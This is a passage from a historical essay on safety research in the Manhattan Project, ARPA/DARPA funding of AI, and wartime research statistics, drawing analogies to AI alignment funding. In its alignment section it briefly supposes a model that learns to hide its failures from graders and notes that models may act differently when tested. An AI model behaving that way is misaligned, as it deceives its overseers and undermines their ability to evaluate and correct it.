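The three men divided the rate of energy loss by the rate of energy gain and called the result the safety factor. The air could burn only if this number fell below 1. To be cautious, they overestimated the gain by assuming that nuclei fused whenever they touched and that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the most energy of any likely outcome. Even so, the lowest safety factor they found was about 1.6, at a temperature equivalent to roughly 10 MeV, or a hundred billion degrees. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, note that a nuclear explosion heats the surrounding air to only a few million degrees, where fusion is far less likely.

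The hot region would also have to be large, because fast particles fly out of a small one before they can pass on their energy. The report estimates that it would need a radius of about 57 metres. By its figures, heating that much air to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material, even if all the energy went into the air. The Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

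The physics was therefore reassuring, but it was checked less thoroughly than it should have been. Before Trinity, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Researchers at Oak Ridge did so only in the early 1950s, using an accelerator built for the purpose, and found fusion less likely than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. For security reasons, the project did not tell these researchers directly why it wanted the measurements. Ord objects that secrecy ruled out outside review and that the scientists, who wanted the bomb for their country, were prone to motivated reasoning. He suggests that a separate team could have looked for flaws in the argument or repeated the calculation independently.

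Ord also points to the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which a hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the predicted force because Los Alamos scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. The margin at Trinity was enormous at any temperature the bomb could reach, so a threefold error would not have mattered there. But the Bravo scientists had missed a reaction altogether, and a wide margin on one reaction gives no protection against another that nobody has considered. LA-602 itself ended by allowing for a remote possibility of some other way of burning and calling for further work.

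### Radiation, accidents and the plutonium injections

Much more work went into routine hazards. Compton's Metallurgical Laboratory (Met Lab) in Chicago developed reactors for making plutonium, and in 1942 he set up a Health Division there under the radiologist Robert Stone. The scientists knew radioactive material was dangerous because women who painted watch dials with radium had developed bone cancer and died in the 1920s and 1930s. Stone's doctors examined workers and counted their blood cells. His physicists measured radiation, designed shielding and enforced a daily exposure limit taken from the existing rules for X-ray workers. His biologists exposed animals to radiation to test whether the limit was low enough.

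Plutonium needed its own safety limit, but almost nobody had handled it. In January 1944 Glenn Seaborg, the chemist who had led its discovery, warned Stone that it might be extremely dangerous inside the body. Within weeks, the project's managers gave 11 milligrams of the scarce weapons material to Joseph Hamilton at Berkeley for experiments on rats. Hamilton found that plutonium settled in bone and left the body very slowly. The project first allowed workers to have up to five micrograms in their bodies, then cut the limit to one microgram in 1945.

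The Health Division could not prevent every injury. The physicist Joseph Rotblat accidentally received 150 rads of radiation at the Los Alamos cyclotron and was severely ill for days, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

Accidental chain reactions were a separate problem. A lump of plutonium or enriched uranium cannot sustain a chain reaction below a certain size, the critical mass, because too many neutrons escape through its surface. The critical mass falls if something around the lump reflects neutrons back. Chemists at Los Alamos therefore worked with small batches and calculated how much each vessel could safely hold. But the weapon designers needed to know the critical mass precisely, so a small group measured it by moving pieces together by hand while listening to a neutron counter.

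Two men died after experiments on the same plutonium core. On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian was working after hours, against the rules, when he dropped a metal brick onto the core while surrounding it with neutron reflectors. He died 25 days later. On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin was demonstrating a similar experiment. He had removed the spacers between two reflecting shells and was keeping the shells apart with a screwdriver, which slipped. He died nine days later. The laboratory then banned doing such experiments by hand and moved them to a site where operators controlled them from about a quarter of a mile away. Both accidents happened after Japan had announced its surrender, so wartime urgency cannot fully explain them; the staff had also got used to a dangerous method and kept using it.

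Some of the safety research itself did harm. Doctors wanted to use the amount of plutonium in a worker's urine to estimate how much the worker had absorbed, but they could not determine the ratio for people from animal experiments. From April 1945 to July 1947, doctors working for the project and then for the Atomic Energy Commission injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients. The first was Ebb Cade, a construction worker at Oak Ridge who was in hospital after a car crash. In 1995 a committee appointed by President Clinton reported that the doctors had expected no medical benefit for the patients and, with one possible exception, had not obtained their consent. Later studies did not link any of the deaths to plutonium, but the doctors had still used sick people merely as a means to get data. Secrecy made this easier, since even the word "plutonium" was classified. In 1947 a commission official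 ordered staff to keep reports of human experiments secret if they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits.

### Dangers to the project and dangers from the bomb

A sick workforce, a wrecked plant or a burning atmosphere would have stopped the Manhattan Project from delivering its weapon. Managers gave the people working on these dangers staff, equipment and the power to change procedures. An arms race, the destruction of cities and worldwide radioactive contamination would result from the project's success. No division or laboratory was dedicated to these dangers, though some people did think about them.

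Fallout from the Trinity test was an intermediate case. A month before the test, theorists warned that the wind could carry radioactive dust to nearby towns. The project posted radiation monitors and kept soldiers ready to evacuate residents, partly because Groves was worried about lawsuits and publicity as well as health. But it did not warn residents beforehand and evacuated no one afterwards.

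Fear of a weapon could even encourage scientists to develop it. In 1943 some leading physicists feared that Germany might poison Allied food with radioactive material from a reactor. They began theoretical work on doing the same, and looked for the isotopes that would be easiest to make and most readily absorbed by human organs. They stopped when further analysis suggested that such a German attack was unlikely.

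A few people calculated what large numbers of bombs would do to the world. In 1945 Los Alamos scientists estimated that between 10 and 100 hypothetical "super" bombs could cause worldwide destruction, mostly through radioactive poisons, according to Business Insider's *Here's How Many 'Super Nukes' American Scientists Thought It Would Take*. *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* (Reines, 1947), a secret ten-page paper, estimated the number of atomic bombs needed to pollute the air. Officials also thought seriously about politics. The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) proposed that an international agency take over the dangerous activities and leave other research as free as possible. The United States had already used two bombs by then, but there had been three earlier attempts to raise concerns about the bomb's dangers.

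#### The Franck Report

James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Germany, led a committee of seven at the Met Lab. By 1945 the laboratory had done most of its work for the bomb, so its scientists had more time than those at Los Alamos to think about the consequences. In *The Franck Report* (1945), Franck, Hughes and colleagues described themselves as "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" of which everyone else was unaware. They argued that secrecy could not preserve the United States' lead for long, because foreign scientists knew the basic physics, and that the country could not monopolize the world's uranium. Even a larger stockpile would not make it safe from a surprise attack, since so much of its industry was concentrated in a few cities. They concluded that only an international agreement could protect the country, and that dropping the bomb on Japan without warning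 would destroy the trust such an agreement needed.

The Franck Report asked the government to demonstrate the bomb first on a desert or barren island before representatives of the United Nations. If agreement seemed hopeless, it advised against even a demonstration, because delay would lengthen the American lead. It argued from national interest as much as from morality. It estimated that rivals might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, though spies had helped it.

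Franck's committee was too late to shape the first recommendation on using the bomb. The Interim Committee, which advised Truman on atomic policy, had concluded on 1 June that the United States should use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. Franck's committee formed only after Compton brought this news to Chicago, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). The Science Panel (1945), made up of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence, advised on 16 June that the government should tell Russia, France and China about its progress before using the bomb. But the panel could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. The Interim Committee reaffirmed its advice on 21 June.

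Groves's censors later inked out a sentence of the Franck Report and altered others. The report had described the bomb as a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb, and they also changed this to a thousand times.

#### The Szilard petition

Szilard tried to reach the president directly with a petition. His first draft, dated 3 July 1945, asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs altogether in the current phase of the war. Mitchell's *The First Nuclear Protest* reports that Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser the next day, asking how to combat Szilard and his colleagues. The final version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), signed by Szilard and 69 others, asked for less. It said that the United States should not use the bomb unless it had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and that even then the president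 should weigh the moral responsibility of setting a precedent.

Neither Truman nor the secretary of war saw Szilard's petition before the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the introduction to the museum's copy, *Szilard Petition* (1945). Officials later made lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, thinks the lists were meant for retaliation, which is plausible but not proved.

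At least a dozen of the 70 signers had posts in biology or health, including the director of the biology division and J. J. Nickson, a doctor who had also served on Franck's committee. The project had hired them to study dangers to its workers, and they came to worry about how the bomb would be used. Probably more scientists opposed an attack without warning than signed the petition. When the Met Lab's director polled 150 of its scientists that July, only 15 per cent wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. Most of the rest preferred a demonstration first, although the largest group wanted a military demonstration in Japan.

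#### Rotblat's departure

Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, asked for permission to go home but did not appeal to the government. In *Rotblat Account*, he explains that he had joined to deter a German bomb. He was shocked in March 1944 when Groves remarked over dinner that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and he left on Christmas Eve.

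When Rotblat asked to leave, James Chadwick, who led the British team, passed the request to the intelligence chief at Los Alamos, who showed Chadwick a thick dossier accusing Rotblat of spying. Chadwick told Rotblat, who showed that much of it was invented. The intelligence chief still forbade Rotblat to tell colleagues why he was leaving, so he told them he was worried about his wife in Poland. They therefore did not hear an argument that might have persuaded some of them. Rotblat later asked them why they had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped to save American lives and others feared for their careers, but he thought most were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

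This is Rotblat's own version, first published in 1985, and it may be too simple. Wellerstein reports the view of Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the British effectively pushed Rotblat out. They were in a dispute with Groves over French scientists and found it convenient to remove non-British members from their team. The historian Stan Norris notes that Rotblat stayed for eight months after the dinner. Rotblat's convictions were real, but his departure is weak evidence that a scientist could simply resign on principle.

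All three cases fit the distinction, though they also show where it is too simple. Senior people did consider the dangers of the product. The physicist Niels Bohr interested Roosevelt in bringing the Soviets into the project as partners, until Churchill blocked the idea. Leaders may have rejected the Franck committee's proposals on their merits rather than suppressed them. But the president, who could have ruled against using the bomb, did not see the petition before Hiroshima, whereas a warning about stored uranium could change a factory's procedures almost at once.

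### How far alignment resembles these dangers

Alignment research addresses both kinds of danger. If a military laboratory trains a model to plan supply routes and the model learns to hide its failures from its graders, the danger is to the project, because the laboratory cannot deliver a planner that officers can use. A wartime government would probably pay to fix this, in line with present military interest in reliable AI. If the model works well and rival governments rush to build much more capable successors that nobody knows how to control, the danger comes from the product. Alignment researchers might study both problems with the same methods, but the Manhattan Project suggests that only work on the first would have a secure place in a crash programme.

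The Manhattan Project investigated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, a danger to everyone on Earth. A few theorists answered the question mostly with pen and paper, and the answer allowed the work to continue, so nobody had to decide whether to delay the bomb for a year of experiments. The episode shows that weapon scientists will take an extreme danger seriously when it could arrive with their first test. It is much weaker evidence of what they would do if the safety research were slow, expensive and inconclusive, which is closer to the situation in AI alignment.

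Two differences give good reason to distrust the comparison altogether. Physicists had most of the theory needed to put an upper limit on the chance of atmospheric ignition, whereas alignment researchers have no equation that gives a safety factor for a general-purpose model. An AI model may also behave differently because someone is testing it, which a plutonium core does not. Each difference makes alignment harder, so even a government as willing to investigate as Oppenheimer was could fail.

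AI is also being developed in a different setting from the bomb. Ord warns that companies may play a larger part in developing today's new technologies than they did in the national bomb programmes. RAND compared AI with four earlier technologies, including nuclear technology, and found no perfect analogue, partly because physical materials and non-physical assets pose different control problems. An inspector can count tonnes of uranium ore, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. Commercial AI also has customers who want reliable systems, so alignment research would have possible buyers besides a wartime government.

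The most serious objection to the claim that war would shrink alignment research is that the Manhattan Project greatly expanded the small field of radiation protection. Taken at face value, this suggests that a crash programme can increase research on danger. But alignment already exists as a field, mostly outside the military, and a war could draw its researchers away from long-term questions even as it paid for more work on immediate ones. The Manhattan Project cannot show how large that loss would be, because before 1942 there was almost no research on reactor or plutonium safety for it to take people from.

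## ARPA and DARPA funding of AI from 1962 to 1993

For most of its first thirty years, American AI research depended on one military agency, ARPA, which at first asked for little in return. From the late 1960s ARPA asked for more, and in the 1980s it tied much of its support to three military applications. The leading laboratories and many of the researchers stayed the same throughout. These researchers had no world war to join and mostly kept working at their own universities. AI is therefore a better test than radar or the atomic bomb of how far money alone can redirect a field.

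### Before ARPA

Private money paid for the meeting that launched AI as a field. In 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to support a summer study of machine intelligence. Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Marvin Minsky of Harvard applied with him. The foundation's officers were sceptical but gave $7,500, mostly for the academics' summer salaries, according to the National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999). Companies paid their own researchers to attend.

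The armed services were already supporting similar work, however. At the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell reported on the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in mathematical logic. The Air Force had paid for nearly all of the work through the RAND Corporation, a research institute it had set up. Newell told Norberg in *An Interview with Allen Newell* (1991) that his interest in the subject grew out of air defence. At RAND he had built simulated radar displays for crews who practised tracking aircraft eight hours a day, which taught him to use computers for something other than arithmetic. In November 1954 a visitor's talk convinced him that computers could process any kind of information, and he spent the weekend designing such a system for air defence. Nobody had ordered him to do this. His first head of department at RAND had told him to "go off and do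 something interesting", and he chose a problem from the air-defence work he was already doing.

The National Research Council's *The Organization of Federal Support* (1999) estimates that the government funded about three-quarters of the computer field before 1960, mainly for defence. At MIT, McCarthy and Minsky started their AI project in the late 1950s with a room, a keypunch, two programmers and six graduate students whom a military-funded electronics laboratory had promised to support but did not know how to use.

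IBM might have taken over the field, but it dropped AI instead. In Aspray's *An Interview with John McCarthy* (1989), McCarthy described a "purge" of AI at IBM in 1959. He had heard that the company thought talk of machines as clever as people was bad for its image. ARPA therefore found a few small research groups rather than a thriving civilian field with customers. Because these groups had no other rich patron, they were much easier to influence than today's frontier labs would be.

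### Licklider's open-ended grants

ARPA opened its computing office, IPTO, in 1962 under J. C. R. Licklider, an experimental psychologist who had worked on air defence. Licklider wanted people and computers to think together. He told the Defense Department that AI was a key to advanced command and control, the systems commanders use to gather information and direct their forces. A commander might want to question a computer in ordinary English or have it find patterns in a large number of reports. This justification was broad enough to cover research on theorem proving, language, pattern recognition, graphics and robots.

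The grants were large and loosely specified. Project MAC at MIT, which developed ways for many people to share one computer, had an annual budget of $2.3 million. It spent about a third of this, roughly $770,000, on AI, with few specific objectives. Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, put a typical grant at the time from the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of basic science, at about $25,000 to $35,000 (Aspray, *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum*, 1989). The Carnegie Institute of Technology, where Newell and Simon worked, and Stanford, where McCarthy had moved, also became major centres. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) joined them in 1966 and built a mobile robot called Shakey.

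Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, quote Newell as saying that ARPA did not control how his laboratory used its grants in the 1960s. The researchers described their plans in general terms, and once the money came, he said, "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with". McCarthy wrote more detailed proposals, but he told Aspray that ARPA's staff "never criticized or attempted to influence what we did with it". Feigenbaum remembered sending in short statements of what he thought was important, and being free to switch to machine learning halfway through the year if he decided it had become the hottest problem. When his early results looked good, Licklider told him that he was asking for too little and should double his budget.

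All three men had benefited greatly from ARPA, and they were recalling events from about twenty or more years earlier. Feigenbaum conceded that to an outsider ARPA could look highly political, with an "in" group made up of the students of a few famous researchers. Roland and Shiman note that IPTO usually recruited its managers from the community it funded. So ARPA did steer AI in the 1960s, but mainly by choosing people and places. It decided that AI would be a big field built around expensive computers at a few institutions, and it left most of the scientific questions to the people it had chosen.

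### The Mansfield Amendment and ARPA's own change of policy

During the Vietnam War, many Americans came to think the military had too much influence over university science. In November 1969 Congress passed an amendment by Senator Mike Mansfield as section 203 of the defence authorisation act. It barred the Defense Department from spending that year's funds on any research project that lacked "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". A basic research project could still qualify if someone could connect it to a military function, though people often describe the amendment as a ban on basic research.

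Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, to review how the Pentagon had carried out the law. According to GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, the Pentagon gave reviewers no criteria, so each service made up its own. The Navy had a category for projects that did not comply as written but would if someone revised the title or stated objectives. The three services reviewed about 6,600 projects and disqualified 434. The disqualified projects still drawing on that year's funds accounted for $8.8 million, about 2 per cent of the research money available. The Navy disqualified a study of tooth decay that it had supported for 14 years, on the grounds that most sailors did not serve long enough to benefit.

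ARPA disqualified no projects. GAO found that ARPA had interpreted the law more broadly than the military services had, and questioned several of its behavioural science projects. One was a plan to spend nearly $9.6 million on computer tools for social scientists, which GAO thought belonged with the National Science Foundation.

ARPA's director told Congress that the agency had turned toward military relevance before the law required it. He said that in late 1967 and early 1968 its new managers had examined every project and asked for a stronger defence orientation wherever the military benefit looked small. He had an obvious motive to tell Congress this. ARPA's clean record in the review is consistent with his account, but it could equally reflect a lenient reading of the law.

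The amendment required ARPA to record the military relevance of each project, but the AI researchers knew almost nothing about the military. Feigenbaum told Aspray that the researchers' first attempts at these statements were so silly that ARPA's staff took over and attached their own to the proposals. The researchers did not see the staff's statements until students obtained them under the Freedom of Information Act and confronted McCarthy with military aims he had never heard of.

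Lawrence Roberts, who became head of IPTO in 1969, remembered the amendment having a more serious effect. He told an interviewer that it had forced his office to include more development work so that it could defend its overall mix of projects. Roland and Shiman report that Congress repealed the amendment the following year, but that the Defense Department kept the policies it had adopted to comply. Feigenbaum called the amendment "the end of Eden", but also "one tiny little nail" among the many that followed.

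ARPA's managers made other changes. Roberts gave AI a formal programme with its own budget line, which exposed it to more scrutiny. In the early 1970s ARPA's director, Stephen Lukasik, began to ask what AI had done for him recently. Researchers responded with a thick report, and Feigenbaum thought the most persuasive part was his own program, Dendral. It worked out the structure of organic molecules from chemical measurements and rivalled expert chemists on some classes of compound. This success in civilian chemistry helped to save AI's military funding, and Lukasik then told a meeting of ARPA's researchers that AI was his long-term investment.

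ARPA became the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in 1972. George Heilmeier, who directed it from 1975 to 1977, complained that it had turned into a second National Science Foundation and wanted its research to serve defence. He required every proposal to answer six questions, including what was new about the idea, how to measure success and what the milestones were. He pushed AI toward uses such as a simulated Navy command centre for running war games. Scepticism about AI had also been growing elsewhere. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill had written a damning survey of the field for a British research council, and an American panel had raised some of the same questions.

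According to Roland and Shiman, IPTO spent about 60 per cent of its money on basic research and 40 per cent on applied research in the early 1970s, and roughly the reverse in the second half of the decade. Heilmeier also held IPTO's total budget flat, so the shift cut funding for basic research by about a third, before accounting for the high inflation of those years.

Some laboratories suffered more than others. Feigenbaum could remember only small cuts to his own budget, if any. McCarthy said that ARPA had claimed to abolish robotics in about 1970 because it wanted "things that go bang", but that his laboratory kept working on robots. He thought the agency's doctrines had changed much more than the work it paid for. His account is a good reason not to measure redirection by official statements alone. But McCarthy ran one of the most favoured laboratories, and he acknowledged that SRI, which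 had committed heavily to robotics, fared much worse.

The law seems to have mattered less than ARPA's own decisions. It made justifying research on military grounds a permanent routine and probably gave ambitious managers a useful argument. But ARPA's turn toward defence began before the law passed, and the hardest years for AI came about five years after Congress repealed it.

### Testing and cutting speech research

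ARPA's speech research shows how the new terms affected one topic. In 1971 Roberts started the Speech Understanding Research programme, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He wanted a computer that could understand continuous speech from anyone, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. His advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, recommended aiming for a 1,000-word vocabulary on a restricted subject, with a few speakers in a quiet room. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and planned a second five-year project.

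After five years, Carnegie Mellon University, formerly the Carnegie Institute, demonstrated two systems. One of them, Harpy, came closest to the original goals and may have exceeded them. Bolt, Beranek and Newman, a research company, demonstrated a third. Nobody tested a fourth system, which SRI had helped to build. ARPA and the researchers had not settled all the details of the tests at the start, and they now disagreed about what the results meant. Some DARPA managers thought the programme had failed. DARPA ended it and never funded the second project.

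Roland and Shiman say that Heilmeier cut speech research because it missed its benchmarks. The National Research Council treats this as disputed and quotes Licklider as saying the project had met its main objectives but lacked "a conspicuously good demonstrable device". Both accounts could be partly right, because the Harpy speech system could have met a loosely defined target without looking very useful to an officer.

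Speech research survived because IBM also funded it and continued to do so. Two of the Carnegie Mellon students, James and Janet Baker, had developed a statistical method that did not use grammar and soon outperformed its competitors. They worked at IBM for several years and founded Dragon Systems in 1982. DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech research in 1984 and gave Dragon the first of several contracts in 1986.

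This time DARPA and the researchers agreed on the tests in advance. The agency and the National Bureau of Standards held annual evaluations on shared tasks, and groups from other countries took part. The best techniques spread quickly between laboratories. But the tests may also have narrowed the range of approaches, because a group with an unusual idea still had to compete on the same test every year. The tests could therefore influence which methods researchers chose even if no officer ever expressed an opinion about them.

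### Strategic Computing

When Robert Kahn took over IPTO in 1979, he wanted to rebuild its support for basic research. His plan grew into the Strategic Computing programme, on which DARPA spent an extra $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. Kahn thought of it as a pyramid, with better chips and tools at the bottom, faster computer designs and AI software above them, and machine intelligence at the top. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, connected the plan to President Reagan's military build-up and to fears about Japan, which had begun an ambitious computer project.

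DARPA chose one application for each of the main services. The Air Force would get a "pilot's associate", an AI assistant for the cockpit. The Army would get a land vehicle that drove itself, and the Navy a system to help manage battles around its aircraft carriers. These goals gave the underlying research a direction. A self-driving vehicle has to interpret images from its cameras, and a pilot with busy hands might need to talk to a computer. DARPA could therefore justify research on vision, speech, language and expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. All of these needed faster computers. DARPA also hoped the applications would interest the services in AI.

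Earlier AI programmes had mainly funded universities and research institutes, but about 60 per cent of Strategic Computing's money went to industry. More than 20 of the programme's 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defence companies.

The National Research Council gives figures for all federal spending on AI research, including Strategic Computing, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Basic | Applied | Total | Applied share |
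|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 44.1 | 61.5 | 105.6 | 58% |
| 1986 | 81.5 | 170.5 | 252 | 68% |
| 1988 | 86 | 188 | 274 | 69% |

Funding for basic research nearly doubled in four years, but its share of the total fell from 42 to 31 per cent. The military build-up thus helped the field while also shifting it toward applications. Strategic Computing does not account for all of this shift, because applied research also rose from 22 to 46 per cent of federal funding outside the programme. DARPA's spending on basic AI research peaked at $44 million in 1987 and fell to $36 million the next year, while its applied spending rose. Officials had some freedom in how they labelled projects, so small changes in these figures mean little, but labelling alone cannot explain so large a rise in applied work.

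Strategic Computing did not achieve the machine intelligence it had promised. Contractors had trouble meeting the milestones of the big projects because the AI did not work well enough or they could not fit it into larger systems. Private investors had followed DARPA into expert systems and into expensive computers built to run Lisp, McCarthy's programming language for AI. Cheaper workstations then destroyed the market for Lisp machines, and customers began to doubt the expert systems, many of which failed when a problem fell slightly outside their rules. Roland and Shiman nevertheless credit Strategic Computing with some remarkable technical successes. Its managers kept the parts that had worked best and continued them under the name of high-performance computing, but no longer aimed for machine intelligence.

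DARPA's supporters could cite the Gulf War, for which the American military used an AI system called DART to plan the movement of troops and supplies in 1990 and 1991. A former director of the agency reportedly said that DART alone had justified everything ARPA had spent on AI. The remark comes second-hand from a report by the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, which had as much interest as the director in the claim being true. Even so, military planners did use AI in a war, though for logistics, which was not one of the programme's three showpieces.

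DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history of Strategic Computing, but their judgement of the program is fairly independent. DARPA officials argued with them over control of the text and eventually withdrew the funding, and the historians never got full access to the agency's records.

### Did military money change the science?

Historians of physics have long argued over whether Cold War funding changed the content of research or only the amount. Paul Forman argued in *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987) that it changed both. He said military money drew American physicists toward techniques and devices that the armed services wanted, while the physicists still believed they were directing their own discipline. Daniel Kevles disagreed in *Cold War and Hot Physics* (1990). He objected that Forman's argument assumes a truer physics from which the money diverted people, and that historians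 cannot say what this would have been. He held that physics is what physicists do, and that the physicists had helped to create the system that supported them.

The history of AI offers evidence for both views. Researchers can feel free while a funder decides which of them will have a large computer, so the memories of freedom at Stanford and Carnegie do not refute Forman. Newell came to AI through simulated radar screens, and SRI's centre set out to build automatons that could work "in a hostile environment". In support of the other view, researchers often led the agency. They staffed IPTO, wrote the proposals, and persuaded Lukasik with chemistry, a subject of no particular military interest.

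Kevles's objection is strongest where there is nothing to compare with the military work, but AI had a few other patrons. Feigenbaum said that the National Institutes of Health had supported his work even more than ARPA had. The institutes paid for research on Dendral and for a shared computer for AI in medicine. DARPA later wanted expert systems for military users. In this area, at least, changing the patron changed the application much more than the basic method. In speech research, however, DARPA's shared tests probably influenced which methods people tried. Kevles seems closer to the truth about AI in the 1960s, and Forman about AI in the 1980s, when research goals came from military applications.

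Without ARPA, there would quite possibly have been much less AI research of any kind, given how quickly IBM lost interest. That makes this history a weaker guide to AI research today, which has plenty of private money. The federal share of American spending on computer research had already fallen from about two-thirds in the 1950s to 15 per cent by 1979.

AI safety in today's sense was hardly a field in these decades. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people should make sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. But the AI topics that historians list for IPTO's early years include nothing like alignment research. The closest work DARPA later supported was probably its testing of speech systems, which resembles assurance research. DARPA's record shows that a military funder can steer AI research, but it cannot show that such a funder would displace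 alignment work, because DARPA had none to cut.

DARPA's treatment of basic research is a rough guide to how a military funder might treat alignment research. Basic research lost money under Heilmeier, when budgets were flat, and gained money under Strategic Computing, when they were growing fast. How alignment research fared might also depend on whether the total budget was growing, and on whether its researchers could say in advance what would count as success. The speech researchers had a target of 1,000 words and still lost their funding in an argument over the test. Alignment researchers would find it much harder to agree on a target.

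## Statistical studies of wartime priorities, secrecy and broken exchange

ARPA changed its policy on AI several times in thirty years, and the field adjusted each time. A world war moves far more people and money at once, so its effects might last longer. Historians can show that wartime radar work left behind an electronics industry, but they cannot easily estimate how large that industry would have been without the war. Economists have tried to answer such questions by counting patents and papers over several decades.

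Most of these studies compare changes in fields or places that a war affected heavily with changes in others that it affected less. They check that both groups were growing at similar rates before the war, then treat any gap that opens afterwards as the war's effect. This only works if nothing else pushed the groups apart at the same time. Because the method measures only the difference between the groups, a field can also appear to gain when the fields it is compared with have shrunk. That is a problem when the question is partly about what happens to the research a war leaves behind.

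### Places and technologies that OSRD paid for

Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, collected the records of 2,254 OSRD contracts. With some additions from the Manhattan Project and elsewhere, they identified 3,137 patented inventions that OSRD had funded, and they matched these to all American patents granted from 1920 to 1979. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, almost twice the share at the peak of the Cold War.

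The study mainly compares "clusters", each of which is one field of technology in one county, by the share of their patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that came from OSRD-funded work. Before the war, patenting had grown at about the same rate in clusters with high and low shares. In those with high shares, it surged during the war, fell back when the war ended, and began to pull away in the 1950s. If one cluster had twice the OSRD share of another, its patenting had grown about 20 per cent more by 1960 and 30 per cent more by 1970.

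The county that contains MIT is an extreme case. Its communications patenting rose nearly 30-fold during the war but had fallen almost to its prewar level by 1948, when the effect would have seemed to be over. By 1965, patenting was more than ten times the prewar level.

Gross and Sampat tested the likeliest explanations for why a programme that closed in 1945 still mattered in 1970. Neither later patents that cited OSRD inventions nor the firms that had held OSRD patents accounted for the growth. Military money kept flowing to many of the same places during the Cold War, but the effect was about as large in clusters that received little of it. The remaining explanation was that local growth attracted more growth. A radio engineer looking for work in 1960, for example, had a good reason to go where the radio companies were. Firms also moved in from other counties and other technologies, new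 firms started up, and the largest patent filer in each cluster became less dominant.

Nearly all the gains went to counties that were already in the top 5 per cent for patents in the 1930s, and most were in electrical and electronic technology. Patenting declined after the war in clusters that had received little OSRD money, so some of the gap probably came from inventors and firms relocating. The authors acknowledge that they cannot separate relocation from new growth.

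Their international comparison gives stronger evidence. In the technologies where OSRD had funded the largest share of patents, American patenting after the war was more than 40 per cent higher than expected from trends in Britain and France. General war damage in those two countries should not distort this figure, because it would have reduced patenting in every technology. Cold War military spending might distort it, because the United States spent heavily on electronics and the comparison does not adjust for that. Still, the results are hard to explain without some lasting change in what Americans invented.

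### New medical subjects and established ones

OSRD's medical branch spent about $21 million in total, roughly the cost of four hours of military operations. Gross and Sampat (2025), in *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, studied what happened to research on the subjects the branch funded. They used software to sort 5.5 million scientific papers published between 1930 and 1970, along with the branch's 590 contracts, by National Library of Medicine subject heading. They then compared the number of papers each year on subjects that had at least one contract with the number on subjects that had none.

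The results depended on how developed a subject was before the war. Funded subjects with few papers in the 1930s had hardly been growing. They grew quickly during the war, and until at least 1970 they produced 50 to 100 per cent more papers a year than before the war, relative to unfunded subjects. Subjects with many papers in the 1930s had already been growing steadily. They also grew quickly during the war, but their output relative to unfunded subjects then slowly fell, returning to its 1940 level by 1970.

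The number of penicillin papers published each year rose from zero before the war to 450 at its wartime peak, then settled at about 150. Research on antimalarial drugs also jumped during the war but then faded, perhaps because malaria mattered less to Americans once their troops had left the tropics.

The medical branch wanted usable treatments and put speed ahead of scientific value, but basic research in the newer subjects still rose by 40 to 50 per cent in the long run, compared with 25 to 30 per cent for clinical research. These figures come from classifying papers by journal, using lists that a commercial indexing service drew up in the early 1970s. Other methods give estimates that differ in size but point in the same direction. American physicists put off basic research during the war, but an applied programme can also leave scientists with new basic questions and better tools for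 answering them.

Companies also kept what they had learned. Before the war, Pfizer mostly made chemicals, mainly citric acid, which it produced by fermentation. The penicillin programme needed that skill, and Pfizer became the Army's biggest supplier. Afterwards it looked for other antibiotics, hired biologists and chemists, and became a drug company.

To test whether the programme mattered or just the war, Gross and Sampat studied the First World War, when military doctors faced many problems but no government programme funded research on them. They digitised lists of those problems and found little sign that research on them surged. Government funding after 1945 did not explain the later results either. If the same holds for AI, a war over Taiwan might have little effect on research unless a government organised and paid for a programme. I would treat this inference with caution, because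 the paper also cites evidence that earlier American wars drew private firms into designing artificial limbs without any such programme.

The main weakness is that the medical branch did not choose its subjects at random. Drug research was already growing faster in the funded subjects before 1940, so some of its later growth might have happened without the funding. The subject headings also come from a list that librarians still update, so a wartime topic that led nowhere may have no heading today. That would make the programme look more fruitful than it was.

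The programme's methods also outlived it. When the programme closed, the Public Health Service took over its forty-odd unfinished contracts, which became the core of the National Institutes of Health's funding for outside researchers. The institutes kept the practice of asking panels of scientists to judge proposals but let researchers choose their own topics, which shows that a peacetime agency can keep a wartime system without its priorities.

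### Whether defence money displaces private research

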